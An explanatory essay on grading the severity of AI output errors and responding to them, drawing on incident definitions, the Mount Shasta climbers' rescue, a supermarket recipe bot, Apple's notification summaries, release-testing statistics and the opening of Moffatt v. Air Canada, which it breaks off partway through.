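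The Omnibus did not change the Act's definition of a "serious incident". The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which covers incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The breach does not have to be serious. The harm must have happened, so if an assistant recommends a dangerous dose of medicine but the parent reads the packet in time, no serious incident has occurred.

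| Term | Is potential harm enough? | Least harm that counts (infrastructure and rights left out) |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard (OECD) | Yes | Any injury, or any harm to property, including financial loss |
| AI incident (OECD) | No | The same |
| Serious AI hazard (OECD) | Yes | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment |
| Serious AI incident (OECD) | No | The same |
| Incident (AI Incident Database) | Only for near misses | Any alleged harm |
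| Serious incident (EU AI Act) | No | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment |
| Safety-critical (MIL-STD-882E) | Yes | Death, permanent disability, three people in hospital, or a million dollars |

### Severity ratings in the MIT tracker

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the harm from each event in the AI Incident Database on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. It began with ten kinds of harm adapted from CSET's list. Four are material (physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage and financial loss). The others are environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democratic norms and loss of privacy. MIT has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Epistemic harm presumably means damage to what people know, so a false answer would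 be rated on its own scale.

According to the AI Incident Database, in April 2025 the tool used a language model to summarise the reports on an incident and make a structured list of the harms. The model then rated each harm in a separate step, using only that list, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. This should stop indignant headlines from raising a rating, but a harm missing from the list can't be rated properly.

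Spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels in about 20% of incidents. On a five-level scale, a two-level difference can separate a nuisance from an injury. Errors were more common for harms that depend on wording, such as differential treatment, than for harms measured in numbers. Human experts are not a firm standard either, since the two reviewers in the June 2026 pilot often disagreed about severity.

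The developers don't claim that the same level represents equal severity across kinds of harm, so a rating of three for financial loss can't be compared with or added to a rating of three for physical harm. Because the ratings describe outcomes, an incident with no reported physical harm rates "negligible" on that scale even if someone came within minutes of dying. For a store deciding whether a wrong answer could be dangerous, a past incident's rating is therefore a minimum estimate of the possible harm.

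The tracker separately assigns each incident a risk level under the AI Act. MIT puts 5% of reported incidents in the prohibited level and 26% in the high-risk level. The remaining incidents, about two-thirds, have a lower level or none. The legal level depends on the system and its use, so it does not measure how badly anyone was affected. For example, a general chatbot can have a low risk level and still contribute to a mountain accident.

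### Three climbers on Mount Shasta

Gemini allegedly advised three inexperienced young men from Roseville, California, to pack too little food and water for a climb of Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot volcano. They set out on 29 August 2026 and were later rescued. They told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied heavily on Gemini for both the route and packing, according to CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta*. The sheriff's office called this "a critical misstep".

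FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* gives the Forest Service's timeline. The men left their camp at about 3 a.m. on Sunday with food and water for an eight-hour climb. At 1 p.m., an hour past the rangers' turnaround time, they had reached only 11,000 feet. They discussed turning back but went on. At 3 p.m. they met two other groups, one of which advised them to turn back and the other to continue. They reached the summit at 7 p.m., about 16 hours after leaving camp.

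On the way down, the phone they were navigating with died, and they strayed far off the route in the dark. One of them, who had packed away his headlamp to save its battery, fell and injured his knee. They stopped around midnight without warm layers, a shelter, or enough food and water. Rangers reached them at 9:30 the next morning. Several attempts to lift them out by helicopter failed because of strong winds, and they walked down.

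Local officials disagree about how much to blame Gemini. Nick Meyers, the Forest Service's lead climbing ranger there, said AI was not totally to blame. "It wasn't terrible information," he told Jefferson Public Radio, and he attributed much of the trouble to "poor mountain sense" and bad decisions. The station's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) also reports that Gemini recommended simple carbohydrates over fats because fats digest too slowly. The men had also used YouTube and a smartphone app. They later told the Forest Service that they had relied too much on AI "rather than our own critical thinking".

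One way to divide the blame is to ask what would have happened if Gemini had given good packing advice. The Forest Service recommends carrying enough for "a long day or two" on Shasta. With that much food and water, the men would have had a less miserable night, but they would still have passed the turnaround time twice, lost the route when the phone died, and needed help. The bad advice probably made the consequences worse without causing the emergency. That conclusion changes if Gemini also gave the eight-hour estimate, because both the late summit and the short supplies would then have come from its advice. The press accounts don't establish whether it did, and nobody has published the conversation.

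Under-prepared climbers are clearly nothing new, and they get into the same trouble without any reported help from AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Utah hikers rescued after perilous, freezing 36-hour trek on Mt. Shasta* (2026) describes a couple aged 19 and 20 who became stranded that October. They too had planned for a single day and lacked adequate food, water and clothing, and their phones had died. It was about 15°F (−9°C) when they called for help. The article doesn't mention AI, which is weak evidence that they didn't use it.

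Doubt about what the advice did affects blame, but it doesn't lower the grade of the failure, which depends on what the advice could do. On this mountain it could plausibly have contributed to a death. According to the U.S. Forest Service (2025), two climbers died on Shasta that year, both on the Clear Creek route, where the three men had also started. The route is considered the easiest way up, but in poor weather and visibility climbers can stray onto steep, glaciated terrain. In the OECD's terms, the case is a serious AI hazard, and also an ordinary AI incident if the advice contributed to the knee injury. It is not a "serious incident" under the AI Act unless the injury turns out to be much worse than reported.

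Two other AI errors on Shasta in 2026 led to no rescues. One woman told rangers she had camped in a prohibited area because ChatGPT said she could. Like the packing list, this was a confident wrong answer about local conditions that a call to the ranger station would have corrected. Its worst plausible result was probably a fine or an order to move her tent, so it was a quality defect. Another visitor had printed an AI-generated map that Meyers called "really bad". The map apparently hurt nobody, but following it could lead a climber into the same canyons, so it belongs with the packing list as a safety-critical failure. The two errors had similar outcomes and are classified differently because of the harm each could plausibly have caused.

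The same packing error would be trivial elsewhere. Suppose Gemini had underestimated the food and drink for a birthday picnic in a city park by the same proportion. The guests would have gone hungry for half an hour while someone walked to a shop. Gemini's arithmetic and wording could be identical in both cases. Perset and Aranda make the same point about risk in general, noting that an explosion at a chemical plant is a greater risk in a densely populated area than in an empty one.

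### The supermarket recipe bot

In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave offered an AI meal planner, built on an OpenAI model, that suggested recipes for the leftovers customers typed in. It first attracted attention for unappetising ideas such as a stir-fry with Oreo biscuits. People then began entering household products, and The Guardian reported in August that the bot had turned water, bleach and ammonia into an "aromatic water mix" and recommended it as a refreshing drink. Mixing bleach with ammonia gives off toxic fumes that can badly injure the lungs.

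Pak'nSave said it was disappointed that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately and not for its intended purpose. Press reports described no injuries, and the people who typed in "bleach" were almost certainly testing the bot. The same weakness produced both the bad stir-fry and the potentially lethal drink, since the system had no working check on whether an ingredient was food or whether the result was fit to eat.

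The company's defence, which concerned how people used the product, has some force because few people would mix the drink by accident. But most safety definitions also cover uses outside the intended purpose. Perset and Aranda include harm from unintended uses and from deliberate misuse. The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that goes against the intended purpose but may result from ordinary human behaviour. Typing a silly ingredient into an open text box is ordinary behaviour that could come from a child, or from someone listing the contents of a cupboard without much thought.

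### A grading procedure

The car makers' three scales transfer fairly well to AI products if graders also consider whether people rely on the output. A faulty brake acts on the car directly, whereas a wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody accepts it. A grader can therefore ask what the worst plausible harm is, how many people receive the wrong answer in a situation where it matters, how many of them rely on it, and how many discover the error in time.

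The worst plausible harm should come from a chain of ordinary steps that the grader can write down. "A parent measures out the dose, the child takes it, and the parent repeats it every six hours" passes the test. "A viewer is so upset by a wrong date in a recap that he crashes his car" does not. If several harms are plausible, the gravest one sets the grade, which is also the rule that MIT FutureTech gave the experts who used its severity table. The other three answers combine into a count:

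people left with an uncorrected error = people exposed × share who rely on it × (1 − share corrected in time)

Not all of these people come to harm, so the count is an upper limit on the number harmed. The table applies the procedure to the error in Amazon's *Fallout* recap, which placed a 2077 scene in the 1950s, and to an assistant's wrong dose of children's paracetamol. All the figures are invented.

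| | Wrong TV recap | Wrong medicine dose |
|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | Confusion about the plot | Liver failure, death |
| People exposed in a month | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Share who rely on it | 80% | 80% |
| Share corrected in time | 0% | 90% |
| People left with the error | 800,000 | 16 |
| Grade | Quality defect | Safety-critical failure |

The figure of 200 exposed parents is based on an assistant that answers a million questions a month, of which 1% are about doses, with 2% of those answers dangerously wrong. The 80% reliance figure is roughly the rate at which participants in the Pennsylvania puzzle experiments followed a chatbot's wrong answers, and parents may well be more careful. Viewers of the recap have no particular reason to check it, and an error in the video reaches everyone who watches.

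An AI assistant can recommend a wrong dose that looks right. In Britain, pharmacies sell liquid paracetamol for children in two common strengths, 120 mg and 250 mg per 5 ml spoonful. If a parent has the stronger bottle and the assistant gives the correct number of spoonfuls for the weaker one, the child would get roughly double the intended dose. One doubled dose would probably do no lasting damage, but four a day for several days could injure the liver.

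When a user notices an error matters as much as whether they notice it. The early signs of paracetamol poisoning, such as nausea, are easy to mistake for the illness the parent is treating, and the antidote works best within about eight hours of an overdose. A parent who discovers the error on the third day may be too late to correct it. An OECD article, *Name it to tame it*, lists reversibility among the dimensions of harm for a similar reason. A customer can return a jacket and a diner can refuse bacon on ice cream, but some liver damage is permanent.

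The share corrected in time also has the largest effect on the result. If it falls from 90% to 80%, the number of children left with the wrong dose doubles from 16 to 32, whereas a fall in reliance from 80% to 70% only reduces the number to 14. The share differs between users, too. Joe D., the partially blind man who asked Gemini about his medical records, would find it harder than most people to check a packet. A company that tests its assistant only on healthy, confident adults could easily overestimate how many errors users catch.

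If one in twenty of the children left with the wrong dose suffers lasting harm, that is about ten children a year. The estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low, since the assistant's error rate and the parents' behaviour are both guesses.

Under ISO 26262, exposure and controllability can move a malfunction down to QM even if it could kill. For consumer AI, it seems better to categorize a failure by its worst plausible harm and use the other three answers to decide how urgent it is. Car engineers have decades of data on how people drive, but nobody has comparable data on how parents use chatbots, so a low estimate of reliance is often just a hopeful guess. The drawback is that some very unlikely failures, such as the bleach drink, keep the more alarming label, though their count should show that few people are at risk.

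### Many small harms

A utilitarian might object that the procedure ranks failures by their most dramatic result, when many small harms can outweigh a rare grave one. The recap confused 800,000 people. If each lost one minute, the total would be about 13,000 hours, or a year and a half. An 80-year lifetime is about 42 million minutes. At the lower of the earlier estimates, Google's AI Overviews produce about seven million wrong answers an hour, so if each one wasted a minute of somebody's time, the total would reach a lifetime every six hours. Most of them surely waste nobody's time, but there are enough errors for small harms to add up.

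Existing schemes handle diffuse harms badly. MIT acknowledges that its tracker misses harms that build up over many events because it rates incidents one at a time. Paeth and colleagues describe harms spread across thousands of people, which may be invisible in any one person's case, as among the most pressing for a database to identify and the hardest to analyse. Perset and Aranda allow smaller incidents to add up to a serious one, which is why their definitions include the phrase "series of events", but they don't specify how many it takes.

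Philosophers disagree about whether small harms add up in this way. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped in a television station's transmitter room, getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as strong as his. Alastair Norcross disagrees, arguing that most people accept higher speed limits that they know will cause some deaths in exchange for shorter journeys. He concludes that they seem to accept that enough small benefits can outweigh a death.

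A company can grade a failure without settling this argument, because the grade and the total measure different things. A safety-critical grade means that someone could be injured or killed and that an average satisfaction score won't reveal the problem. The total is how much trouble the failure causes. A company needs both, since it would neglect a flaw that wastes millions of hours if it used only the grade, and using only the total would lead it to fix the recap and leave the wrong dose alone.

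Some errors give many people a small chance of grave harm, which can be mistaken for many small harms. Suppose an assistant tells a million households to replace smoke-alarm batteries every three years when the maker recommends every year. If the longer gap raises each household's chance of a death by one in 200,000, it causes about five deaths, and none of the affected households can trace the death to the assistant's answer. The error would probably never produce a reported incident, but it is safety-critical under the procedure because the worst plausible harm to each household is death.

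### Assistants with no fixed use

General-purpose assistants are harder to grade because they have no fixed use. A grader can list what could go wrong when a drive-through system takes a food order, including an allergic reaction, but Gemini drafts emails, summarises novels and plans climbs. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI system by its capability to serve a variety of purposes, while whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider intends. An assistant that its provider offers for general use, with no mention of preventing accidents, therefore has no safety function, whatever people ask it.

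The provider's freedom to define the purpose is limited because, under the Act, the intended purpose includes uses the provider describes in promotional material as well as in instructions. If a company advertises its assistant as a trip planner, trip planning is part of the assistant's intended purpose, and a grader can fairly ask what happens when it plans a trip badly.

Grading each use of a general-purpose chatbot separately is more useful than grading the whole product by its worst ordinary use. Grading the whole product would accurately label every such chatbot safety-critical, but the label would no longer distinguish a wrong dose from a wrong film title in the same product. If an assistant gives ten million answers a day and 0.5% of them are about medicines, its provider can measure the error rate for those 50,000 answers separately. Car engineers similarly grade each malfunction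 in each driving situation, such as driving slowly through a car park or overtaking on a motorway.

How someone will use an answer is usually clear from the request. A question that mentions a three-year-old and a bottle of paracetamol is almost certainly about a dose, and someone who asks what to pack for the summit of Mount Shasta is probably going to climb it. Companies can also study their logs to see how people use an assistant, but outside graders have to guess.

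Other requests give no hint of how the product will be used. A commuter walking from the station to the office and a climber going to 11,000 feet in October can both ask a store's AI assistant whether a jacket is waterproof. If the assistant wrongly says yes, the error is a quality defect for the commuter but a safety-critical failure for the climber, because wet clothing in freezing weather can cause fatal hypothermia. The type of jacket could give the store some idea of the use, since climbers probably buy more expedition jackets than raincoats, but the two conversations would look the same in its records.

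## Deciding what to do about an unreliable product

A failure's grade shows how urgent it is, but the right fix depends on its cause. For example, a warning under every answer would not stop a store's search from fetching the page for the wrong jacket. The table lists eight common responses and the causes they address, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Warning labels cost almost nothing to add, but they come late in the table because they leave the fault in place.

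| Response | Cause it addresses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding in sources | Missing or outdated knowledge | Keeping the sources up to date |
| Letting the system decline | Guessing | Questions that get no answer |
| Ordinary code | Weak skills such as arithmetic; missing checks | Writing a rule for each case |
| Asking the user to confirm | Misheard or mistyped input | A few seconds from every user |
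| Handing over to a person | Requests the system handles badly | Staff time |
| Warning label | Too much trust in the output | Users' time, if they act on it |
| Narrower scope | A weakness in one kind of request | That part of the product |
| Withdrawal | A fault that nothing else fixes in time | The whole product |

### Grounding, declining and ordinary code

Grounding supplies facts that a model never learned or that have changed since its training, such as today's price. Judging by Google's AI Overviews, better sources don't fix the other errors. Xu and colleagues found that the sites the overviews cited were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, yet the cited pages didn't support 11% of claims. A source's credibility had little to do with how faithfully the overview reported it. Many of the errors therefore arise when the model turns the page into an answer.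 A store can leave less room for such errors by having its assistant quote the product page's line about rain, although the assistant may still quote the wrong page.

If the search finds nothing useful, the safest reply is "I don't know". The software therefore needs a way to tell when the model is guessing, such as running the same question several times and answering only if most runs agree. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) applies this method to computer programs. The software generates several programs, groups those that do the same thing, and returns one only if its group is a large enough share of the total.

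In the store's test, the model wrongly called the jacket waterproof in six runs out of ten. If the store required at least eight of ten runs to agree, customers would get the wrong answer about 17% of the time. Requiring 16 of 20 would cut that to about 5%. But the store would pay for 10 or 20 runs per question, and most customers who asked about this jacket would get no answer. The method measures only consistency, so if the search had supplied only the wrong page, all ten runs would probably have agreed on the wrong answer.

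Ordinary code, which follows fixed rules, is better than a model at anything with one exact answer. One Foot Tsunami's *Notification Summary Miscues* (2025) shows an AI summary on an Apple device that turned a $4.27 order into a $427 one, apparently because of how the email displayed the cents. Another summary counted three bike rides when the blogger had taken two, and also got the sum wrong. A shop's app can avoid such errors by letting the model write the sentence while code copies the amount from the order record. A voice assistant can use a model to interpret "fifteen minutes" and leave the counting to the phone's clock.

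Code can also check what a model proposes. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) describes a design in which a small model only suggests candidates and a separate layer of checks decides whether to release them. Checking every discount code against the shop's own list would have stopped the 80% discount that the chatbot invented. The weakness of rules is that somebody has to foresee each case. A limit that blocks an order for 18,000 cups of water might also block a caterer's order for 200 coffees, so it makes more sense to pass unusual orders to an employee than to refuse them.

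### Asking the customer or a member of staff

A voice assistant that asks "Fifty minutes?" before it starts a timer gives the user a chance to correct a misheard number. Confirmation works well for faults in the input because people know what they asked for. It doesn't help with questions about the jacket or a dose of medicine, since the customer asked because they didn't know the answer.

Confirmation also takes every customer's time. If a system hears 95% of orders correctly, 19 of every 20 confirmations are unnecessary, and a customer who has said yes 19 times may say it again without listening. It seems better to ask only when a request is unusual or expensive to undo. Restaurant chains don't appear to have published how many wrong orders confirmation catches. Confirmation also helps only if the customer's corrections work, and they didn't for the professor who wanted one pizza.

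Handing difficult cases to a person can raise the success rate of the whole service. *READY or Not* (2026), on AI agents in companies, calculates it like this:

overall success = share the AI handles × its success rate + share staff handle × their success rate

Suppose a store's assistant handles 70% of questions and gets 98% of those right. The overall success rate is about 97% if staff get 95% of the rest right, but about 90% if they get 70% right. *READY or Not* assumes the staff's success rate instead of measuring it, so its margin of error covers only the cases the AI handled. That is a serious gap because the AI hands the hardest questions to staff, who may have little more than a transcript to work from.

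A person can also review outputs before users see them. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, argued that it is irresponsible to leave headline summaries to a model without human review. A newspaper can easily follow that advice because one editor's check covers every reader, but Apple could not because its software summarised a different mix of notifications on every phone, many of them private.

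### Apple's notification summaries

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for Apple's phones, tablets and computers. One of them condenses several notifications from the same app into a short summary on the lock screen. Users can turn it off or, according to Apple's iPad instructions, choose which apps it covers. It reached Britain in December 2024, only on recent models.

Apple's AI feature for summarising news alerts made a serious mistake in the United States on 21 November. According to the BBC's *Apple urged to axe AI feature after false headline*, it summarised a New York Times alert as "Netanyahu arrested", when the article reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. In December, a summary of BBC News alerts falsely claimed that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson,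 had shot himself. The other two items in that summary, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, so readers had little reason to doubt the third. The BBC complained to Apple, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on the company to remove the feature.

On Friday 3 January 2025, Apple's AI feature wrongly summarised BBC Sport alerts as reporting that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before the final began, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple first responded publicly the following Monday. According to MyJoyOnline's *Apple says it will update AI feature after BBC complaint*, it promised an update within weeks to make clearer when text was an AI summary, but did not pause the feature. LBC's *Apple to update AI tools after BBC complaint over inaccurate news alerts* quotes Apple's explanation that the features were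 "in beta", or still being tested, and improving with users' feedback.

The promise of a label brought more criticism, and ten days later, on Thursday 16 January, Apple announced that it was temporarily suspending the news summaries, according to Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*. The suspension covered all news and entertainment apps and started with the test version of iOS 18.3, the iPhone's operating system. Shortly before, the software had also got a Washington Post story wrong, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

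Summaries continued for other apps, with changes listed in The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*. Apple marked the feature as a beta, put the summaries in italics, warned that they might contain mistakes and let users turn them off from the lock screen. It probably suspended only the news summaries because of who could complain as well as where the errors were. A newsroom notices a false headline under its own name, but only the recipient sees a garbled summary of a family's messages. The $427 order appeared two months after the suspension.

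Apple brought back news summaries in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, the successor to iOS 18, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Users now had to choose whether to include news and entertainment apps. Those who included them saw a red warning, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Each news summary carried a permanent label, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". A one-time prompt also asked users whether to continue or turn the summaries off, according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*.

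Apple claimed to have improved the summaries but gave few details. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* quotes Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica, who thought the red warning was the main change. The permanent line fixes one fault, because readers can now tell that Apple's software wrote the sentence and the BBC didn't, but it has no effect on whether the sentence is true.

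There is little evidence on accuracy since then. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, written about a month after the public release, found no reports of new controversies. Its writer used to see about one wrong summary a week and could not recall any since the feature returned. If he had still been getting one a week on average, the chance of seeing none in four weeks would have been about 2%, so the summaries on his phone had probably improved. If the rate had halved, the chance would have been about 14%. He may also have missed some errors.

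Other observers were less impressed. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* describes strange news snippets in the test version. The non-profit AI Forensics tested the Apple model that writes the summaries. Its *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that in 15% of 900 ambiguous social scenarios the model made an association that was not in the text, and 72% of those associations followed stereotypes. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so 15% is not the rate phone owners would see, but the model was still adding details a year after the suspension.

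Google limits AI Overviews less visibly. It withholds them on topics it considers sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing, and aims to show them only where it has high confidence in the answer. As Xu and colleagues point out, Google doesn't publish the criteria, so someone who gets no overview can't tell whether Google lacked confidence in the answer or avoids the topic.

### How many clean tests a release needs

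Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep news summaries switched off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No test can show zero risk, because a failure may not have come up yet, but testing can put an upper limit on the failure rate.

Suppose a product fails at a rate p and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the highest rate that a clean test leaves open is the one that would produce such a test only 5% of the time:

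(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. The usual margin of error doesn't help here because it is zero when there are no failures, a problem *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* also notes.

A company that wants to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,740 in total, and if two fail, about 6,300. *CORE-RL* (2026), on software that learns by trial and error, reports the same pattern for a looser claim. Showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

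The required rate depends on what a wrong answer can do. A company can work it out from the harm it is prepared to accept:

highest acceptable error rate = harms accepted per year / (answers per year × chance that a wrong answer causes harm)

In the invented example of the assistant that gives wrong doses of children's paracetamol, parents ask 120,000 dose questions a year. About 8% of wrong answers leave a parent with an uncorrected error, and one in twenty of those errors causes lasting harm, so 0.4% of wrong answers cause lasting harm. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the assistant would still harm about one child every two years. To reduce that to one every ten years, the company would need an error rate of about 1 in 4,800, which takes about 14,400 trials without an error to demonstrate. A pharmacist who spent two minutes checking each answer would need 480 hours.

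A streaming service might accept a wrong date in one recap out of twenty, and 60 recaps without a wrong date would support a claim that errors are no more common than that. It may not need to sample at all, because every viewer sees the same video and an employee who knows the series can check each one before release. The dose assistant writes a new answer for each parent, so nobody can check them all in advance. If 14,400 expert checks are too expensive, the company should have the assistant decline dose questions, or use ordinary code to display the table from the medicine's leaflet.

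Measuring rates this low by counting is slow even without human checkers. In one test, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counted eight failures in 100,000 outputs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 16 per 100,000. The paper's faster method is to measure the failure under conditions that make it more common, then extrapolate to the rare case. The further it extrapolates, the less certain the estimate.

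All these numbers hold only if the test questions resemble real use. Pharmacists who write test questions would probably always state the medicine's strength. If 30% of parents leave it out, and the assistant gets 1% of those questions wrong and all the others right, the true error rate is 3 in 1,000, but the assistant would pass all 3,000 of the pharmacists' questions. Three thousand rewordings of one question would also be a poor test, because the results would not be independent. Questions that real users have asked, with personal details removed, make a better test.

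The n in the formula also counts answers, so it should exclude questions that the system declined. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses this principle to limit the error rate of models that grade other models' work, counting mistakes only among the cases that a model judged. If an assistant answers 300 of 1,000 test questions without a mistake and declines the rest, the error rate of its answers could still be as high as 1%.

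### Stopping a test early

Testers are often tempted to stop as soon as the results look good. Suppose a company plans 3,000 trials, sees one failure and continues to 4,740, the number required when one failure is allowed. This gives the company a second chance to pass, which lowers its real confidence from 95% to about 92%.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a method that estimates the chance that the next request will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen. Testers can check the results after every trial and stop whenever they like. The paper concentrates on new kinds of failure because developers can often fix known failures or plan for them.

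The method works like a series of bets in which a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that new kinds of failure still turn up in at least 1% of trials. At the largest stake, each trial without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.01, and each trial with one removes 99% of it. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence against the claim, no matter how many trials it takes.

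With no failures, the gambler reaches the target after 302 trials, almost exactly the number the 3/n rule requires. But a single failure would nearly bankrupt a gambler who bets this boldly, so Li and colleagues average over smaller stakes and later starting points. By their formula, a test with no failures would need roughly 470 trials, because the tester is free to stop at any time.

The method gave tighter limits than the standard alternatives on records of AI coding agents at work. A store could apply it to an assistant's conversations, but someone would have to decide whether two failures are the same kind. If the assistant wrongly calls one jacket waterproof and another machine-washable, a strict tester would count two kinds of failure, while a lenient tester would count one and finish sooner.

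### Retesting and rolling back

A release test applies only to the version tested. A new model, new instructions or a new search index can introduce failures, and an update can improve one measure while making another worse. When Google moved AI Overviews to Gemini 3, Webb found more right answers but fewer that the cited sources fully supported, a decline that a company tracking only right answers would have missed.

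*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a system that automatically decides whether to release new versions of one company's internal marketing assistant. It tests each version with a bank of questions and measures task success, memory of the earlier conversation, speed, safety, and whether answers that need evidence cite it. The system approves a version that meets all five targets and rejects one that scores below 70% of the target on any measure. An engineer reviews the rest.

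The question bank grew from 59 questions to 133 over four weeks and 38 runs. The software rejected two versions, and without the measure of evidence it would have approved both. Maiorano had a language model judge a sample of 60 cases, and the model's judgments barely agreed with the software's (kappa 0.13). The model could not detect slow replies or requests sent to the wrong part of the system, while the software missed poor content that the model caught, which is a good reason to use both kinds of check.

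A system like this is better at detecting a large drop in quality than a rare dangerous answer. Maiorano calls its 95% safety target near-zero tolerance, but a version that fails one safety test in twenty would pass. The question bank is also small, so a clean run of 133 questions shows only that the failure rate is below about 2.3%. If an update made 0.5% of answers dangerous, about half of all such runs would miss the problem. A store could run a small bank after every change and the long test only after changes that affect its riskiest answers.

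Rolling back, or returning to the previous version, is often the fastest remedy for a bad update because it works before anyone has found the cause. It is possible only if the company kept the old model, instructions and search index, and a store that rents its model may find that the supplier has retired the old version. Releasing an update to 1% of customers first limits the damage. If customers ask 10,000 dose questions a month, about 100 would go to the new version. Rolling back doesn't help customers who have already had a wrong answer. An email and a refund would do for a wrong answer about a jacket, but parents given a wrong dose for a sick child need a phone call the same day.

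### Whether a warning is enough

Companies have a reasonable case for releasing imperfect products with warnings. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC that companies have no systematic way, apart from human oversight, to guarantee that a model will never hallucinate. A ban on errors would therefore keep nearly every such product off the market, and many people would lose something useful. The 9to5Mac writer who saw a wrong summary every week still considered the feature one of Apple's most useful. Real use also reveals faults that testing misses, and adults can decide for themselves whether a summary that is usually right is worth having.

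The case against a warning is that it shifts checking from the company to its users, most of whom won't do it. heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* makes this objection, though it cites no data. The browsing records are consistent with it, since people opened a cited source in about 1% of visits to AI Overviews. A product's design can also contradict its warning. In the BBC's analysis, placing AI text at the top of a search page implies that it is reliable, whatever the small print says. The problem is greater with Apple's summaries, which reach people who have not typed a question or opened a chatbot, as The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* notes. To check a summary, users have to open the original notification, which the summary was supposed to save them from doing.

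Neither side has a good experiment to support its view. When the BBC reported on Apple's summaries in December 2024, Apple had not disclosed how many complaints it had received about them. It also does not appear to have compared users who see the new label with users who don't, which would be a simple test for a company that controls the software.

If each of the 10,000 parents who ask about a dose every month spends two minutes checking the answer, together they spend 333 hours a month. The company's test of 14,400 answers would take 480 hours, and the company would have to repeat it after each major change. Over time, it takes much less work for the company to check thoroughly than for every user to do so, and the company knows more about where its product fails.

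Warnings work best when they are specific and the check is easy. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it gives users no reason to check any particular one. A parent who reads "Your bottle may be 120 mg or 250 mg per 5 ml, so look at the label" knows what to check and where. For the jacket, a link to the product page and a note to check the waterproof rating would probably be enough, because the shopper can return the jacket if it leaks. For a dose, if the company hasn't run the long test, even a well-worded warning is not enough and the assistant should decline the question.

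## Legal consequences of an unreliable output

If a store's AI assistant gives a wrong answer and the store won't put things right, the customer can sue. What the customer has to prove depends mainly on the type of harm. Someone who lost money usually has to show that the company misled them, and often that it was careless. Someone who was injured may be able to use product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they took every care. This legal distinction is similar to the one between quality defects and safety-critical failures, except that a compensation claim requires harm that has already happened.

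### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out requests made after the trip.

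Moffatt bought a ticket for CA$794.98 and a return ticket for CA$845.38, then applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada did not pay. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that it contained "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt then filed a claim with British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that resolves certain disputes worth up to CA$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*.

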